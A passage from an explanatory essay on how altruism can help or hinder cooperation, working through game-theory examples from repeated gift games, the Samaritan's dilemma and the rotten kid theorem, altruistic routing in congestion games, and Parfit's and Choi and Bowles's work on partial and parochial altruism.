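*Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?* (Nakao, 2008) shows that the effect of altruism depends on how quickly the cost of giving rises. In its model, two people give each other gifts. The table shows the discount factor they need to keep up the best level of giving when a gift of size g is worth g to the recipient.

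| Altruism weight | Gift costs g² | Gift costs g⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1/9 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| 1/4 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 1/2 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

When a gift of size g costs the giver g⁴, small gifts cost almost nothing, so even slight altruists are generous without an agreement. People with an altruism weight of 1/9 give 48% of the best amount. They therefore lose little if the agreement ends, and cooperation is hardest to sustain at middling levels of altruism. When the cost is g², the same people give only 11% of the best amount without an agreement, so the threat of losing it remains strong and altruism helps sustain cooperation at every level.

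### A threat that fails and one that works

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can only cooperate or defect, so altruists stop being willing to punish with mutual defection all at once, when their altruism passes a certain level. Alger and Weibull calculate that level for grim trigger. In the dilemma above, the threat works only up to a weight of 1/4, because above that altruists aren't willing to defect on a defector. From 2/3 upwards, altruists can cooperate without a threat. Between 1/4 and 2/3, grim trigger can't sustain cooperation at any discount factor.

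Alger and Weibull leave other strategies aside, and the following calculation isn't in their paper. At a weight of 1/2, the players are in a game of chicken. In each equilibrium without randomising, one player defects and gets a utility of 10, while the other cooperates and gets 5. The players could agree that if one of them cheats, they will switch permanently to the equilibrium in which the cheat cooperates. Mutual cooperation gives each player 9, so cheating gains 1 immediately and loses 4 in every later round. A discount factor of 1/5 is therefore enough to sustain cooperation, compared with 1/2 for selfish players.

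This threat is credible because both players are doing the best they can at every stage. The cheat would rather give in than have both defect, since mutual defection is worth only 3. The victim prefers 10 to the 9 they got before, so they have no reason to forgive. Selfish players can't use anything this effective, because a selfish cheat can always secure 2 a round by defecting.

| Altruism weight | Discount factor needed with permanent mutual defection | Discount factor needed if the cheat must give in |
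|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | Not credible |
| 1/4 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1/2 | Not credible | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | Not credible | 0.10 |
| 2/3 | No threat needed | No threat needed |

A gap like the one between 1/4 and 2/3 opens up only when partial altruists are playing chicken, so the second threat is always available in such a gap. In any prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives the highest total, altruists using this threat also need less patience than selfish players do. The threat even works in the sharing game. If the cheat has to hand over the whole loaf every day and gets no cheese, altruists with a weight of 1/9 need a discount factor of only 0.26, compared with 0.29 for selfish players. The cheat complies because bread is worth nothing without cheese in that game, so they might as well let the other person have it. The failure in these games is therefore limited to one kind of punishment,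 the one economists most often assume.

In practice, the second threat works only if both players agree about who cheated. If each blames the other, both defect and get a material payoff of 2.

Alger and Weibull make the same comparison for moralists, who give weight to what would happen if others acted as they do. In this dilemma, the gap under grim trigger is narrower for moralists, running from 1/3 to 1/2 on their own scale. In the sharing game, though, moralists find it somewhat harder than altruists to sustain cooperation.

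In some games, even the harshest credible punishment fails. Povey (2012), in *The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism*, imagines islanders drinking beer in adjoining gardens. Each in turn finishes a bottle and either walks to the bin or throws the bottle into a neighbour's garden. Throwing it lowers the neighbour's payoff by 1, while walking lowers the drinker's own payoff by somewhere between 0 and 1. If anyone throws a bottle, the others can aim theirs at that person's garden from then on.

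When every length of walk is equally likely, selfish islanders can keep the island free of litter if their discount factor is at least 0.5. The required discount factor is lowest, at 0.42, when the islanders' altruism weight is also 0.42. It is about 0.65 at a weight of 0.8, and however patient the islanders are, some weight just below 1 makes a litter-free island impossible. Highly altruistic islanders dislike throwing bottles at anyone. They also don't much mind being the target, because a bottle that lands in their garden might otherwise have landed in someone else's.

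Povey's result is about whether the island can be perfectly clean. Very altruistic islanders come close without any threats. At an altruism weight of 0.8, they throw a bottle only when the walk would reduce their own welfare by more than 0.8, which loses an average of 0.02 per bottle. Selfish islanders who face no punishment lose an average of 0.5.

### Do kinder people punish less?

In all these games, people punish because of the agreement, by withdrawing help or choosing a different target. People also punish out of anger. *Is altruism bad for cooperation?* (Hwang and Bowles, 2012) models a group whose members each choose how much to contribute to a shared project and can then give up some of their own payoff to punish anyone who contributed too little. Members resent those who contribute less than half the maximum, but altruism offsets the resentment.

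Suppose each of five members contributes an effort e between 0 and 1 at a cost of e²/2, and each unit of effort is worth 0.3 to every member. Resentment alone would lead members to put a weight of −1/8 on the payoff of someone who contributes nothing. Without altruism, everyone contributes 0.5, just enough to escape punishment. If members also put an altruism weight of 1/20 on each other's payoffs, they forgive more, and contributions fall to 0.3. Each member's material payoff then falls from about 0.63 to 0.41. Contributions return to 0.5 only when the altruism weight reaches 1/6, because members then want to help enough to contribute that much.

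Hwang and Bowles cite evidence that kinder people punish less. In an experiment with American students, a one-standard-deviation increase in altruism reduced spending on punishment by 0.13 standard deviations. Russian adults who contributed more to a shared fund punished low contributors less, after allowing for how much everyone else gave. Both effects are differences between individuals, and the first is small. They don't show that a group of altruists would contribute less, since altruists also need less punishing.

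Lending offers a more direct test. In some microcredit schemes, small groups of borrowers are responsible for each other's loans, so the lender relies on them to put pressure on anyone who doesn't pay. Nakao cites a study by Ahlin and Townsend in Thailand, which found that groups with stronger social ties repaid less. Guinnane suggested a similar reason for the failure of German-style credit cooperatives in rural Ireland, where neighbours may have been too close to penalise each other. Reluctance to punish could explain both cases, but close neighbours may also farm the same land and suffer the same bad harvests, which would make them default together even if they were willing to punish.

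### The Samaritan's dilemma

Altruists who can't bring themselves to withhold help may also find that others rely on it too much. The economist James Buchanan called this the Samaritan's dilemma in 1975. If you will always help someone in need, they have less reason to avoid being in need.

Lindbeck and Weibull (1988), in *Altruism and Time Consistency*, showed that when two people care about each other's welfare, one may still free ride on the other's concern. For example, people who expect their family to look after them in old age have less reason to save.

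Both sides can do this at once. Suppose two fishermen have lean seasons at different times of year. Each can put food aside in advance, which lowers his own welfare by 4. If he doesn't, he will go hungry, which lowers it by 20, unless the other rescues him with fresh supplies, which lowers the rescuer's welfare by 6.

A fisherman with altruism weight a rescues his friend if 20a is more than 6, so if a is above 0.3. When he decides whether to save, he compares his own cost of 4 with the 6 his friend would have to pay, which he counts as 6a, so he saves only if a is above 2/3.

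| Altruism weight | Would rescue the other | Saves | Cost to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | No | Yes | 4 |
| Between 0.3 and 2/3 | Yes | No | 6 |
| Above 2/3 | Yes | Yes | 4 |

In the middle range, neither fisherman saves, each has to rescue the other, and both end up worse off than selfish fishermen. Not saving is better for each whatever the other does, so this isn't a coordination failure. Both would gain if they could commit never to help, but neither would believe the other's promise, because at a weight of 1/2, for example, a fisherman who sees his friend go hungry can spend 6 to prevent a loss he counts as 10.

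Compulsory saving would solve the problem, and Lindbeck and Weibull suggest that social security systems may work partly in this way. They also apply the argument to organisations. A department that knows head office will cover its losses has less reason to avoid them, which the economist János Kornai called a "soft budget constraint". *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* points out that altruists who can't commit themselves may instead do something undesirable to discourage others from exploiting them later. For example, a parent might buy too big a house so that there is no money left to hand out.

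A willingness to rescue people is still valuable when bad luck, rather than a choice, puts them in need. If the fishermen's stored food spoiled more than one time in ten, selfish fishermen would lose more than 6 each on average from going hungry. Altruists who never saved would then be better off than selfish people who always saved.

### Two ways for a family to save

The Samaritan's dilemma can also become a coordination problem. Barczyk and Kredler (2021), in *Blast from the past*, credit Lindbeck and Weibull with showing that when a parent and child simultaneously decide how much to save, there can be two equilibria. In the "virtuous" one, the child saves and needs no help, while in the "rotten" one, the child saves little and the parent helps later.

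Suppose a parent has 12 to spend over two periods and a selfish child has 8.5. Each person's payoff is the sum of the logarithms of what they spend in each period, so each would like to spend the same amount in both periods. The parent's altruism weight is 1/2, so in the second period the parent will help until the child has half as much as the parent.

| | Parent spends | Child spends |
|---|---|---|
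| Virtuous equilibrium | 6, then 6 | 4.25, then 4.25 |
| Rotten equilibrium | 5.1, then 5.1 | 7.7, then 2.6 |

In the rotten equilibrium, the parent expects to help the child and saves 6.9 instead of 6. The child expects more help because the parent has saved more, and so saves less, which makes the parent's expectation correct. If the parent instead expects the child to manage alone, the parent saves only 6. The child then does better by saving, so the parent's expectation is again correct.

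The child prefers the rotten equilibrium, but it wastes money. The child spends a total of 10.3, three quarters of it in the first period, and would be much happier spending 5.1 in each period. The parent could achieve that at the same cost by giving the 1.75 at the start and nothing later.

Barczyk and Kredler show that early gifts can work this way when the parent gives first and the child saves afterwards. Suppose the parent has 6 to spend in each period and the child starts with 8. If the parent gives nothing at first, the child spends 7 and receives 1.3 from the parent in the second period. But an early gift of 0.2 makes the child just rich enough to prefer saving, and the parent doesn't have to help again. Barczyk and Kredler call this a "shot to autarky", and say that earlier researchers missed it because they assumed that people's choices change smoothly with their wealth. This is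 harder to achieve when the relationship has no fixed end, because the child can spend the gift and ask again.

### The rotten kid theorem

The economist Gary Becker was more optimistic. In his rotten kid theorem of 1974, he argued that if the head of a family cares about all its members and gives money to each of them, even the selfish ones will do whatever maximises the family's total income.

Suppose a parent earns 100 and a selfish child earns 20. With the same altruism as before, the parent gives the child 20, leaving the parent with 80 and the child with 40. The child can now earn 10 more in a way that costs the parent 30. If the child does so, family income falls from 120 to 100, and the child ends up with only 33 after the parent's gift. A child who understands this will turn down the extra 10.

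This works only if the parent gives last. Once the parent has given, the child has nothing more to lose and will take the extra 10. A parent who foresees this and has to give first will give only about 3. They end up with 67 and 33, so both are worse off. Jack Hirshleifer illustrated this with King Lear, who gave his daughters everything and then had to depend on their gratitude.

The Samaritan's dilemma calls for the opposite order, in which the parent gives first, because a child who can expect no more help has good reason to save and work sensibly. In *Samaritan vs. Rotten Kid*, the economist Bouwe Dijkstra (2002) worked out when each order leads selfish people to produce the outcome an altruist most wants.

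| Who moves first | When the altruist gets the best outcome |
|---|---|
| The altruist | A small change in a selfish person's choice affects only that person's payoff |
| The selfish people | They can't change how much it costs the altruist to make them better off |

The second condition holds when people care only about money, because a dollar given to a child always costs the parent a dollar. It fails when a child's choices change how much the child values money. Bergstrom (2005), in *The Rotten Kid Theorem*, gives the example of a child who enjoys spending more when they have more free time. By working too little, the child gets more out of each dollar and so can attract a larger gift, even though the family earns less. Saving too little has a similar effect, because a child who has already spent their money gains more from each extra dollar. Bruce and Waldman (1990), in *The Rotten-Kid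 Theorem Meets the Samaritan's Dilemma*, found that Becker's model produces the Samaritan's dilemma when it is extended from one period to two. Bergstrom adds that the theorem can fail dramatically when a family faces an all-or-nothing choice, such as whether to move.

Biologists had a similar argument about whether natural selection makes young animals serve the interests of the whole family. Richard Alexander thought so. Richard Dawkins replied that offspring value a sibling's reproductive success only half as much as their own. Alexander conceded the point, but added that parents can impose their will because they are bigger and stronger. Bergstrom describes a genetic model in which offspring tend to serve their parent's interests if the genes for juvenile and parental behaviour are usually inherited together. If the genes often separate, some offspring can "blackmail" their parents into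 giving them too much.

Many parents face both problems at once. A daughter who works in the family shop decides how hard to work and how much of her wages to save. If her parents wait to see how the shop does before they help her, she has a reason to work hard but also a reason to save little. If they give her a fixed sum at the start, she has a reason to save it but less reason to work hard. They may do better to give her some money towards her savings early and a share of the profits later, provided she believes they will give her nothing more.

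## Altruism in traffic and cost sharing

Parents can usually see how a child responds to their help, but a driver who takes a longer route to ease a traffic jam is helping strangers and can't know what they will do with the extra space. Computer scientists study altruism in large groups with games in which the cost of using something, such as a road or a shared building, depends on how many people use it.

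Researchers usually judge the results by two ratios. The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. If the lowest possible total travel time for a town's drivers is 100 hours, and the two equilibria take 120 and 200 hours, the price of stability is 1.2 and the price of anarchy is 2. For a class of games, each ratio is the highest value that any game in the class can reach, so a typical game may do much better.

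### Ten households and an old heating plant

*The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) shows how altruists can get stuck with an expensive facility. Suppose n households split the cost C of an old heating plant equally, and a new plant serving them all would cost only 1.

A household that switches alone pays the full 1 for the new plant instead of C/n for the old one. The others still have to pay C between them, so their bills rise by a total of C/n. Switching therefore saves the household C/n − 1 and costs the others C/n. With an altruism weight of a, the household stays if

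C/n − 1 ≤ a × C/n

which rearranges to

C ≤ n/(1 − a)

Ten selfish households can get stuck sharing a plant that costs up to 10. If each household gives the others' costs half the weight of its own (a = 1/2), the limit rises to 20. At that limit, each household pays 2. A household that left alone would pay 1 instead, but the others' bills would rise by 2 in total, which it counts as 1, so it has no reason to leave. The group keeps paying 20 for something it could have for 1. Selfish households would leave a plant that costs 20, and each departure would raise the remaining households' bills, giving them more reason to follow.

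Full altruists can remain stuck with the old plant however much it costs, because a household that leaves alone adds 1 to the group's total bill. Even if nine of the ten left together, the total would go up by 1, because the last household would need the old plant. The price of anarchy is therefore infinite.

The best equilibrium improves at the same time. For ten households, Chen and colleagues' upper limit on the price of stability is 2.93 if they are selfish, 1.96 if a = 1/2, and 1 if they are fully altruistic. One meeting would be enough for ten neighbours to agree to leave the old plant, since they would all gain by switching together. The result is more worrying for groups too large or scattered to meet, such as users of an outdated technical standard.

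### Drivers who stay on the wrong roads

In a linear congestion game, each driver chooses a route, and the time a road takes is a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the number of cars on it. Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues showed in 2010 that if all drivers have the same altruism weight a, from 0 to 1, the price of anarchy is (5 + 4a)/(2 + a), which rises from 2.5 for selfish drivers (a = 0) to 3 for full altruists (a = 1).

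Chen and colleagues give a three-driver example that reaches this limit. In the version for full altruists, each driver has their own main road and side road. A main road takes 2 minutes per car on it, and a side road takes 1 minute per car. Each driver can take their own two roads, or a detour along the other two drivers' main roads and one of their side roads.

If everyone takes their own roads, each spends 3 minutes, for a total of 9. If everyone takes the detour, there are two cars on every main road and one on every side road, so each driver spends 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 minutes, for a total of 27. A driver who switches back alone saves 1 minute but costs another driver 1 minute. The total stays at 27, so a full altruist has no reason to switch. (If main roads took 1.9 minutes per car, switching back alone would make the total slightly worse.)

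Selfish drivers never have this problem here because each does better on their own roads whatever the others do, so they always reach the total of 9. Altruism has added a bad equilibrium, as it did in the exam game. In other networks, selfish drivers can also end up in a bad equilibrium. If main roads took only 1 minute per car, for example, the detours would be an equilibrium for them too, with a total of 15 instead of 6.

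The best equilibrium, by contrast, again improves as altruism increases. Chen and colleagues prove that the price of stability is at most 2/(1 + a), and Bilò (2013) calculates its exact values in *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context*. The table lists these values, along with the price of anarchy for all networks and for parallel roads, where every driver picks one road from the same set.

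| Altruism weight | Price of anarchy, all networks | Price of stability, all networks | Price of anarchy, parallel roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 1.58 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 2.8 | 1.22 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.37 | 1.25 |

As altruism rises from 0 to 1, the worst equilibrium gets worse and the best one gets better. Chen and colleagues explain that a change of route can affect many other people. Altruists consider these effects, so they are willing to keep their current route in more situations than selfish drivers are. This creates extra equilibria, some better and some worse than any that selfish drivers could sustain. When drivers are self-effacing, even the best equilibrium gets worse, and both ratios grow without limit as *a* increases.

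On parallel roads, altruism improves even the worst case. Suppose two drivers each value a minute of the other's time at *a* minutes of their own. Each can take a short road, which takes 1 minute for every car on it, or a long road, which always takes 2 + *a* minutes. If both take the short road, they spend 4 minutes in total. A driver who moved to the long road would lose *a* minutes and save the other driver 1 minute, which the first driver values at *a*, so neither has a reason to move. The lowest possible total is 3 + *a* minutes, with one driver on each road. The ratio of these totals is 4/(3 + *a*), which Caragiannis and colleagues proved is the worst possible for parallel roads. As *a* approaches 1, this ratio falls to 1, meaning that no time is wasted.

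A driver who switches between parallel roads affects only the road they leave and the road they join. If the traffic is badly spread, some driver can reduce the total by moving alone, and a full altruist will make that move. In the three-driver network, by contrast, the total falls only if at least two drivers switch at about the same time, and it reaches its minimum only if all three do.

This good result assumes that each driver settles on one road. Suppose ten drivers choose at random among ten identical roads, where a trip takes 1 minute for each car on the road. They spend 19 minutes in total on average, compared with 10 if each takes a different road. Choosing at random is an equilibrium however altruistic the drivers are, for the same reason that altruists collide at a doorway.

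Altruism can also leave the worst case unchanged. Suppose one doctor can open a clinic in the north or the south of a town, and a second can open one in the north or do nothing. Each half of the town that has a clinic gains 1. If the first doctor opens in the north and the second does nothing, neither can raise the total by changing their choice alone. The total stays at 1, although it would be 2 if the first doctor were in the south and the second in the north. Chen and colleagues prove that in a broad class of games like this, the worst equilibrium always achieves at least half of the best possible total, and that altruism doesn't change that limit.

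According to *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making* (2024), the best objective that can be designed for individual drivers reduces the price of anarchy in linear congestion games to about 2.01, which is better than under selfishness or full altruism but still about twice the optimum. The paper therefore studies drivers who decide in groups, which would let them make the kind of joint switch that the three drivers need.

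### Altruists among selfish drivers

On busy roads, one car makes almost no difference to the traffic, so researchers often treat traffic as a continuous flow. If everyone is a full altruist, total travel time is always the lowest possible, which removes the problem the three drivers had. But Brown (2020) shows in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* that full altruists can do a lot of harm when they share the roads with selfish drivers.

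In a version of Brown's example, 50 altruistic and 50 selfish drivers need to cross a river. A bridge takes 1 minute for every five cars on it, so it takes 10 minutes with 50 cars. A tunnel always takes 10 minutes, and a long way round always takes 19. The altruists' vehicles are too tall for the tunnel, but the selfish drivers can take any route.

If the people in the tall vehicles were selfish too, 50 cars would take the bridge and 50 the tunnel, and everyone would cross in 10 minutes. But a full altruist also counts the delay to others. With 50 cars on the bridge, using it takes the altruist 10 minutes and delays the others by 10 minutes in total, so the altruist takes the 19-minute route around to save a minute overall. This makes the bridge faster than the tunnel, so a selfish driver switches from the tunnel to the bridge. In the end, all the altruists spend 19 minutes going around,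 all the selfish drivers spend 10 minutes on the bridge, and the tunnel is empty. The average travel time rises from 10 minutes to 14.5.

This is the only equilibrium, so the drivers haven't failed to coordinate on a better one. Each altruist correctly calculates the effect of leaving the bridge if all the others keep their routes, but other drivers change routes too.

If the long way round took almost 20 minutes, the average would be almost 15 minutes. Brown proves that when delays are linear, altruists can increase the average travel time by at most 50% over all-selfish traffic, at least in networks made by joining roads end to end or side by side. The increase can be greatest when half the drivers are altruists. If a tenth or nine tenths of them are, the increase can't exceed 10%.

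The worst case grows as delays get steeper. If travel time can rise with the fourth power of traffic, an even mix of altruists and selfish drivers can triple total travel time compared with all-selfish traffic, while all-selfish traffic never takes more than about 2.15 times the optimum. With linear delays, mixing in altruists can raise the total to as much as 3/2 of the all-selfish level, and all-selfish traffic takes at most 4/3 of the optimum. The paper's title is based on these comparisons, but the worst networks for selfish drivers differ from the worst networks for mixed traffic. In the river example, selfish drivers waste almost no time.

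Putting the altruists under one manager may not help. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (2026) considers altruistic self-driving cars among selfish human drivers. If each extra car adds at least as much delay as the one before, a centrally managed fleet reaches the same equilibrium as altruistic cars that choose their own routes. To do better in the river example, the manager would have to anticipate that selfish drivers will refill the bridge, and be able to commit to a plan. Such a manager would keep the fleet on the bridge and leave the tunnel to the selfish drivers, and everyone would cross in 10 minutes.

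### When altruistic drivers are sure to help

The tunnel that only some drivers can use is important to Brown's result. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, prove that adding altruists never increases the total if three conditions hold:

- The network consists of roads joined end to end or side by side.
- All drivers can use all routes.
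- Drivers can combine the sections of road in any way that gets them to their destination.

A two-stage journey shows why the last condition matters. In each stage, drivers can take a city street, which takes 1 minute for every five cars on it, or a ring road, which always takes 10 minutes. A traffic rule prevents them from taking the ring road in both stages. They can also take a bypass that covers the whole journey in just under 30 minutes.

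If 100 selfish drivers make this journey, half take the street in the first stage and half take it in the second, and everyone arrives in 20 minutes. Now suppose 50 of them are full altruists. With 50 cars on a street, an altruist counts 10 minutes of their own time and 10 minutes of delay to others. A route with one street and one ring road then counts as 30 minutes, so the altruists take the bypass. The selfish drivers use the free space to take the street in both stages and still arrive in 20 minutes. The average travel time rises to almost 25 minutes. If the traffic rule were lifted, the altruists could take the ring road twice, and the average would return to 20.

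Few cities meet all three conditions. Cross streets are enough to violate the first condition, since a grid isn't just roads joined end to end or side by side. For most cities, then, the theorem doesn't guarantee that altruists will help, but it doesn't imply that they will do harm either.

### When everyone is partly altruistic

Brown's drivers are either fully altruistic or completely selfish. A similar loss can occur when everyone is partly altruistic. In Corts's example, roommates' total payoff falls from 80 to 72 when they become partly altruistic, even though the game has only one equilibrium.

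A different example, with two neighbours, shows how this can happen. One owns a car and decides whether to lend it. The other chooses between a nearby job and a distant one reachable only with the car. The owner's payoff is listed first.

| | Neighbour takes the nearby job | Neighbour takes the distant job |
|---|---|---|
| Owner keeps the car | 10, 10 | 10, 0 |
| Owner lends the car | 9, 13 | 2, 17 |

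A selfish owner keeps the car, so the neighbour takes the nearby job, and the total payoff is 20. If both have an altruism weight of 1/2, the owner prefers to lend the car whichever job the neighbour takes. The neighbour then prefers the distant job, because it adds 4 to their own payoff and takes 7 from the owner, which the neighbour counts as only 3.5. The total falls to 19. Full altruists would reach 22, because the owner would lend the car and the neighbour would take the nearby job. Half-altruists do worst because their altruism is enough to make the owner lend the car but not enough to keep the neighbour from taking the distant job. Each pair has only one equilibrium, so there is nothing to coordinate.

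### Cooperators in a crowd

In *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024) look beyond traffic and ask when a mixture of altruists and selfish people can do worse than selfish people alone. In their model, each member of a large population chooses one of two actions and gets the average payoff from playing against everyone else. They prove that altruists can do harm only if each extra cooperator adds more to total welfare than the last and there are enough altruists.

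In terms of the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the first condition is R + P > S + T. This is the same condition under which partial altruism turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt instead of a game of chicken.

Their example has T = 22, R = 21, P = 20 and S = 1, so defecting together is almost as good as cooperating together, and cooperating with a defector is far worse. Selfish people all defect and get 20. Suppose instead that half the population are full altruists who cooperate and the rest defect. Cooperators then get an average of 11 and defectors 21, so the overall average is 16. An altruist who switched to defecting would gain 10 but lower the others' total payoff by 11. Each altruist therefore keeps cooperating, although the average would rise to 20 if they all defected.

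Hill and colleagues show that a population made up entirely of altruists could do equally badly, in an equilibrium where 47% cooperate and 53% defect, but that outcome is much less likely to last. If slightly more than 47% cooperated, every altruist would want to cooperate, and the average would rise to 21. If slightly fewer did, they would all want to defect and would get 20. But when half the population is selfish, the altruists can't bring cooperation above 50%, so they stay near the worst point.

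### Groups that never settle

Some groups of selfish and altruistic people have no equilibrium unless people choose at random. *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (Hoefer and Skopalik, 2009) describes three selfish drivers and one full altruist who choose between two identical roads. Each road takes 4 minutes with one car, 8 with two, 9 with three and 11 with four.

With two cars on each road, the total travel time is 32 minutes. If the altruist moves to the other road, three cars take 9 minutes each and one takes 4, so the total falls to 31. But a selfish driver on the busier road can then cut their own time from 9 minutes to 8 by switching, which puts two cars on each road again. The altruist then has a reason to move again, and the cycle never ends.

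The cycle depends on an unusual pattern of delays, in which the second car on a road adds 4 minutes and the third adds only 1. On real roads, each extra car usually adds at least as much delay as the one before. When parallel roads have delays like that, an equilibrium always exists. Hoefer and Skopalik also prove that one exists in every network with linear delays, whatever the mixture of altruists and selfish drivers.

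### What happens on a city's roads

All the ratios above come from networks that researchers designed to be as bad as possible, so we can't infer from them how often drivers would encounter similar networks.

*Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) describes a traffic simulation of the German city of Ingolstadt in which 40% of the vehicles were self-driving cars that learned their routes by trial and error. When these cars tried only to shorten their own journeys, they raised other vehicles' travel times by 1.7%. When they also took into account the delay each of them caused to others, the increase was 1.1%. The researchers measured the delay a car caused by rerunning the simulation without that car.

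So partial altruism helped other road users in Ingolstadt, even though the self-driving cars shared the roads with selfish drivers. The benefit was small, and so was the harm that selfish routing had done. Both percentages cover only other vehicles. In Brown's river example, the altruists lose time themselves but hardly slow anyone else down, so a full comparison would also have to count the self-driving cars' own journeys.

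## Altruists who care about different people or judge differently

The altruistic drivers in the last section all want to reduce the same total travel time. Many unselfish people don't share an aim like that. Parents put their own children first, scientists disagree about whether a discovery is safe to publish, and trustees of a charity argue about what would be fair. People like these can work against each other even if none of them wants anything for themselves.

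### Two parents and two children

The philosopher Derek Parfit raised this problem in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?* (1979) and developed it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Most people believe they have special duties to their children, pupils, clients and others close to them. In what Parfit calls common-sense morality, these duties usually come before helping strangers. By this morality, a parent should save their own child from some harm rather than save a stranger from a somewhat greater one, but should not spare their child a bruise rather than save a stranger's life.

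Suppose Ruth and Carl can't communicate, and each has a child who faces two harms, one of size 1 and one of size 2. Each parent can either save their own child from the smaller harm or save the other's child from the larger one. The table shows what happens to the children, with Ruth's child first.

| | Carl saves his own child | Carl saves Ruth's child |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth saves her own child | −2, −2 | 0, −3 |
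| Ruth saves Carl's child | −3, 0 | −1, −1 |

Whatever Carl does, Ruth's child is better off by 1 if she saves her own child. The same is true for Carl, so each child suffers a harm of 2 instead of 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though neither parent is thinking of themselves. Ruth would save Carl's child only if she gave that child more than half the weight she gives her own. If both parents gave the other's child a weight of 1/3, they would face this dilemma whenever the larger harm was between one and three times the smaller.

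In Parfit's most extreme case, each of two parents has four children in mortal danger and can save either one of their own or three of the other's. If both save their own, two children live instead of six.

Parfit thinks that dilemmas between two parents are rare but that dilemmas among many people are common. Poor fishermen who each catch as much as they can for their children may leave all the children hungry. The same problem can arise when people give priority to someone other than their children. If two prisoners' lawyers make the choices in a prisoner's dilemma and each puts their own client first, both clients do worse than if neither lawyer had. Governments that put their own citizens first can have the same effect.

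Selfishness fails in this way too, but Parfit thinks the failure is more serious for a morality. A theory of self-interest advises individuals and doesn't have to work as a code for everyone, whereas most accounts of morality treat it as an answer to how we should all act. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, summarises Parfit as claiming that only common-sense morality "fails in its own terms". Ruth and Carl can regret the result without caring about the total harm, because each wanted to protect one child and that child ended up worse off.

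Parfit's remedy is to revise common-sense morality for these cases. Ideally, everyone would stop giving priority to their own children when doing so together would make all their children better off. If some people won't go along, a parent should still take part if enough others do. Suppose ten families fish the same lake. A family that limits its catch lowers its own children's payoff by 3 but adds 1 to the payoff of every family's children, including its own. Four families are enough, because if four hold back, their children each gain 4 and lose 3, which is better than if nobody held back. But parents acting only out of love for their children would leave the scheme, since a family that left would raise its children's payoff from 1 to 3. Parfit therefore thinks parents need a moral rule against leaving.

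Despite Parfit's argument, the families can still empty the lake without breaking this rule, because none of them has to hold back if each expects fewer than four to do so. The revised morality turns a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, and is also open to Regan's complaint about act-utilitarianism.

Communication would solve the problem. Ruth could do most for her child by promising to save Carl's child if he promised to save hers, and common-sense morality tells people to keep their promises. Parfit takes this as a sign that common-sense morality favours the revision. A defender could reply that common-sense morality already condemns free riding as well as broken promises. Most people would blame a father who overfished while his neighbours held back, even if he did it for his children, so Parfit may be describing what decent parents already believe. This defence works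 well for the fishermen but not for Ruth and Carl, who are strangers with no shared arrangement to free-ride on.

The revision also requires parents to give up their priority only when their own children will gain. If Carl couldn't help Ruth's child, the revised rule would let Ruth save her own child from the harm of 1, while a full altruist would save Carl's from the harm of 2. And Parfit doesn't think parents should always be disposed to follow the revised rule. A parent who could let one of their own children die to save three of a stranger's might not love their children enough, and Parfit thinks such love is worth having even though more children sometimes die as a result.

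### Loyalty to one's own side

People loyal to a group can do more damage than parents do, because they can help their own side by hurting another. Suppose two teams of three play a game. Each player has a token worth 2 and can keep it or spend it on a fight, which gives every member of their own team 1 and takes 1 from every member of the other team. Selfish players keep their tokens. Players who care about teammates but not rivals spend theirs if their altruism weight for teammates is above 1/2. If all six do this, each gains 3 from their own team's fighting and loses 3 from the other's, so they end up with nothing, while selfish players would have 2 each. Full altruists would also keep their tokens, because they count the rivals' losses.

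Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, argue that altruism towards one's own group and hostility towards others could have evolved together. They simulated 20 groups of 26 people who could inherit two traits, altruism and parochialism. Altruists give up something of their own to provide a benefit that their whole group shares, and parochial people are hostile to other groups. Only people with both traits fight, because fighting requires both hostility towards the other group and willingness to risk death for one's own.

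Each trait alone is a disadvantage, and so is being a fighter. But groups with many fighters tend to win wars, and their children replace the people who died on the losing side. Evenly matched groups avoid fighting, so fighters mostly go to war against groups that have fewer of them. The simulated population spends most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, 4% of people are parochial altruists and 24% of dealings between groups are hostile. In the warlike state, two thirds are parochial altruists and three quarters of dealings are hostile. War kills 3.6% of the warlike population in each generation. Choi and Bowles cite an estimate for early humans more than three times as high, so their result doesn't depend on an implausible amount of war.

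The loyal groups do badly even apart from the deaths. In the simulation, each member of a group made up entirely of altruists gains 0.01 from sharing, while each member of two entirely tolerant groups gains 0.026 when the groups deal peacefully with each other, even if none of them is an altruist. These numbers are assumptions, not measurements of prehistoric life.

Choi and Bowles say there is no evidence that the genes in their model exist. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) write in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* that most scholars now find the genetic version of the theory implausible. The model might still describe how people's attitudes change over a lifetime or a few generations. If so, conflict should make people both more altruistic towards their own group and more biased against other groups. Böhm and colleagues tested this in five studies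 with 1,121 people and got mixed results. Among the Nyangatom, an Ethiopian people who often fight their neighbours, those living near the border were more altruistic towards other Nyangatom than those living inland, but no more biased against a hostile group. In the United States, people who saw more conflict between two groups were slightly more biased, but no more altruistic.

### Helping your group or hurting the other

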